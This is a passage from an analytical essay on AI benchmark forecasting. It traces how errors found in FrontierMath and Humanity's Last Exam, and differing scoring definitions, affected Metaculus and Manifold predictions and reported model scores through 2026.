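Less than two months later a model passed 85%, though on a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI had been fixing individual problems, and then used AI to review the whole test. In January 2026, for example, it changed several models' scores because of faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said in a notice of 11 May that the AI review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid.

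Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June 2026, after people had checked the flags. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the base set, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. The corrected and removed problems make up 42% of the original test, whereas the 2024 sample check had suggested about 5%.

All scores rose on the new version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record earlier in the year with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The difference between the two models' scores is due partly to real progress and partly to the repair of the test.

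If a third of the original problems had wrong answers or unusable statements, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%, plus any points from happening to match a wrong answer. The 293 forecasters on the Metaculus question were therefore probably estimating the chance of a score that no system could have reached. Faulty problems may also largely explain the "wall" at 70%, since Burnham had allowed for errors in only 10% of the problems.

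By the same reasoning, the best score of 2025, 40.7% on all the problems, could correspond to as much as 61% on the sound ones, which is inside the middle half of the Metaculus forecast from February 2025. That is an upper limit, because models also got credit for some faulty problems. Still, the February forecasters may have judged the models' mathematical ability more accurately than the official result suggests, but overlooked the test's defects.

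Claude Fable 5's score may not satisfy the Manifold market, because the market's creator ruled in December 2024 that only "the original FrontierMath benchmark" counts. The trader who had asked about this suggested an exception for small corrections, but changes to 42% of the problems do not seem small.

For later models the threshold hardly matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, equivalent to missing one of the 41 non-public problems. Cotra had predicted about 80% on Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2026, and Claude Fable 5 exceeded that by the middle of the year. Epoch AI has since moved on to unsolved problems. Its *AI in math* lists a collection from January 2026 and FrontierMath Erdős from September, a set of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all open when Epoch AI chose them. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in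 the formal language Lean, so a computer can check the proof without an answer key.

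## The Humanity's Last Exam question, March 2025 to 2026

Metaculus opened its question on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), on 18 March 2025, about two months after the exam came out. People had until 31 December 2025 to forecast the best score an AI would get on the full exam before 2026.

### The scores forecasters had in March 2025

The scores published by then suggested very different rates of progress. Models without tools had hardly improved. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* lists 8.8% for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 8.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. But on 2 February OpenAI reported 26.6% for Deep Research, an agent built on o3 that searches the web and analyses data before it answers.

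A straight line from o1 to Deep Research rises by about 9 percentage points a month and passes 100% around October 2025. A line from o1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below 10% at the end of 2025. Neither is a sensible forecast, and the first line connects a model without tools to an agent with them.

The pace of progress on older tests is a better guide. Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, told Fortune (2025) that Deep Research's gains could soon look tiny if later models improved as fast as earlier ones had on previous academic tests. On MATH, for example, the best score rose by roughly 3 points a month between the test's release and June 2022. At that pace, Deep Research's score would reach about 60% by the end of 2025, and o1's would reach just under 50%.

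### How the forecast moved

The first forecasters expected slightly more than that, but the median soon dropped to around 50%:

| Forecasters | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64.6% | 50.6% to 75.1% |
| 24 | 55.4% | not shown |
| 24 | 49.3% | 43.5% to 57.4% |
| 54 | 51.9% | 40.1% to 62.5% |
| 60 | 50.1% | 38.6% to 61.6% |

The two readings with 24 forecasters could be in either order. The last two date from the end of June 2025 or later, because they come from lists of related questions beside two Metaculus questions that had closed on 29 June, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022).

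The middle half of the forecast widened from 14 points to 23, although forecasts normally narrow as the deadline approaches. This may be because forecasters disagreed about which scores counted. On 9 July, Elon Musk's company xAI reported 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which used tools. A month later, the best score on the official leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, was still 25.3%. If the last reading was taken after 9 July, the combined forecast put at least a quarter of its probability below a score that xAI had already announced.

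### Which score counts?

The title of the Metaculus question specifies the full exam, but some developers report scores only on the 2,158 text-only questions, leaving out the about 14% of the 2,500 questions that include an image. Systems usually do better on the text-only questions. Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on them, 6 points more than on the whole exam, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Zoom, the video-call company, compiles the leaderboard from developers' own reports and has its own system on it.

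Tools can make a bigger difference. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 45.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with tools. The newsletter post *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* noted that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 31.4% for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis got the lower score even though it leaves out the questions with images. It evidently gave the model no tools and may also have given it less time to think.

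An agent that can search the web may also find the exam's answers there, since Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the questions and other people have copied and discussed them. For most of the systems on Zoom's list, the developers mention some kind of filter against this, but Zoom warns that blocking one website is not enough.

To make searching less useful, Scale AI had looked for questions that a model got right only with a search tool, checked them by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. The final set of 2,500 questions came out on 3 April 2025, sixteen days after the Metaculus question opened. Scale AI found that models scored about the same on it as on the earlier version. But its leaderboard mostly covers models without search, so that finding is weak evidence of how Deep Research, which scored 26.6% on the earlier version, would do on the final set.

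The best score of 2025 therefore depends on the definition:

| What counts | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Full exam, with tools, any developer's own figure | Zoom Federated AI, 53.0% (29 December) |
| The same, leaving out Zoom's system | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0% (11 December) |
| Text-only questions, with tools, any developer's own figure | Zoom Federated AI, 55.2% (29 December) |
| Center for AI Safety's dashboard | Gemini 3 Pro, 38.3% (as of 2 February 2026) |

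The last figure comes from Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the model itself was out in time for the deadline. The dashboard lists the score under text capabilities, so the score may not cover the questions with images. Google reported that the same model, with tools, scored 45.8% on the full exam.

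The title of the Metaculus question doesn't exclude tools or developers' own figures, so the most natural answer is 53.0%, or 50.0% if a score from the company that keeps the list isn't trusted. The final rules may have been narrower, and it is unclear which figure Metaculus accepted. On the natural reading, the last recorded median, 50.1%, was within 3 points of the outcome. If the dashboard's figure is used instead, that median was about 12 points too high, and the outcome was just below the middle half. The first median, 64.6%, was too high on every reading.

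Manifold's market was similarly ambiguous, because it accepted Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources". Traders put the chance of a score above 50% at 55% in May 2025 and 11% in December, with most of the fall probably coming in the autumn. The FrontierMath forecasts fell similarly that year. On a second Manifold market, *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, traders put the chance of a score of 50% or more at 37% around May and 57% in August.

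GPT-5.2 Pro then scored exactly 50.0%, which is not above 50%. Zoom's score of 53.0% was, but it came two days before the deadline and was not on Scale AI's leaderboard. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 2 points either way, so chance alone could have decided whether GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 50%.

### Wrong answers in the exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a check of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Human experts and an AI system compared the official answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

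The way the makers chose questions made such errors likely. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question normally reached human reviewers only if leading AI models got it wrong. If the official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, so the question looked hard. Of more than 70,000 submitted questions, 13,000 passed this filter. If just 2% of the submissions had wrong official answers, nearly all of those 1,400 questions would have passed and made up about 11% of what the reviewers saw. The reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

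The exam's makers had paid people to report errors, but that programme ended on 21 March 2025, three days after the Metaculus question opened. After FutureHouse's check, the makers ran their own and revised the exam's paper. In the revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put the share of disputed answers on a health-focused part of the exam at 18%, or 25% with a method closer to FutureHouse's.

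The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 unresolved. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Two independent groups then proposed repairs for the faulty questions.

These numbers overstate the exam's flaws, because some of the corrections concern only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of all the questions.

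This estimate warrants some caution because the team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and used AI models to help find and repair errors. Using them may have pushed some corrections towards the answers that models tend to give, which would raise scores without making the exam more accurate.

Even so, the audits make very high thresholds look unrealistic. Chemistry and biology make up about 18% of the exam, so FutureHouse's error rate there would lower a perfect solver's score by about 5 points, even with no errors elsewhere. That alone makes the threshold in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* about the highest score possible. If a quarter of all the questions are faulty, the limit is closer to 75%, about the top of the first Metaculus range (75.1%), plus whatever a system gains by matching wrong answers. In May 2025 Manifold traders gave a 6%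 chance to a score above 90% that year, which was probably impossible.

The errors matter less for the median. A gain of 7 to 10 points would have raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 50.0% to 57–60%, still below the 64.6% that the first forecasters expected.

### Scores and forecasts in 2026

An AI system reached that first median about three months after the deadline. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic reported 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview on the full exam, with tools. No system on Zoom's list had beaten that score by 23 July, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.2 points. Without the images, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% in tests by Artificial Analysis.

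The best score on the official leaderboard, now Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 54.8% in November 2026. That was more than double the best score in August 2025 and higher than any tool-using system had scored on the full exam by the end of that year.

Good Judgment Open's question about the best score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard closes on 18 December 2026. An early forecast gave a 34% chance to a score from 50% to just under 55%, 45% to one from 55% to just under 65%, and 21% to one from 65% to 75%. A day earlier, each of the seven possible ranges had a one-in-seven chance, so the forecast probably came from very few people. They were right to expect a large rise from 38.3% if the dashboard's scores are similar to those on the official leaderboard.

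The makers have prepared replacements for the original exam. One is HLE-Rolling, which they keep correcting with help from outside experts. For the version of 17 September 2026, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had kept private. Scale Labs says researchers can switch to it once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point where errors in the exam prevent scores from rising further.

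The other is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that came out five days later. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models answer them without tools. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with this set in its overall ranking of models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus 5.5 scored only 58% and Astra 50% on the knowledge half, where looking things up would presumably help most. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has since scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, though different testers' scores may not be strictly comparable.
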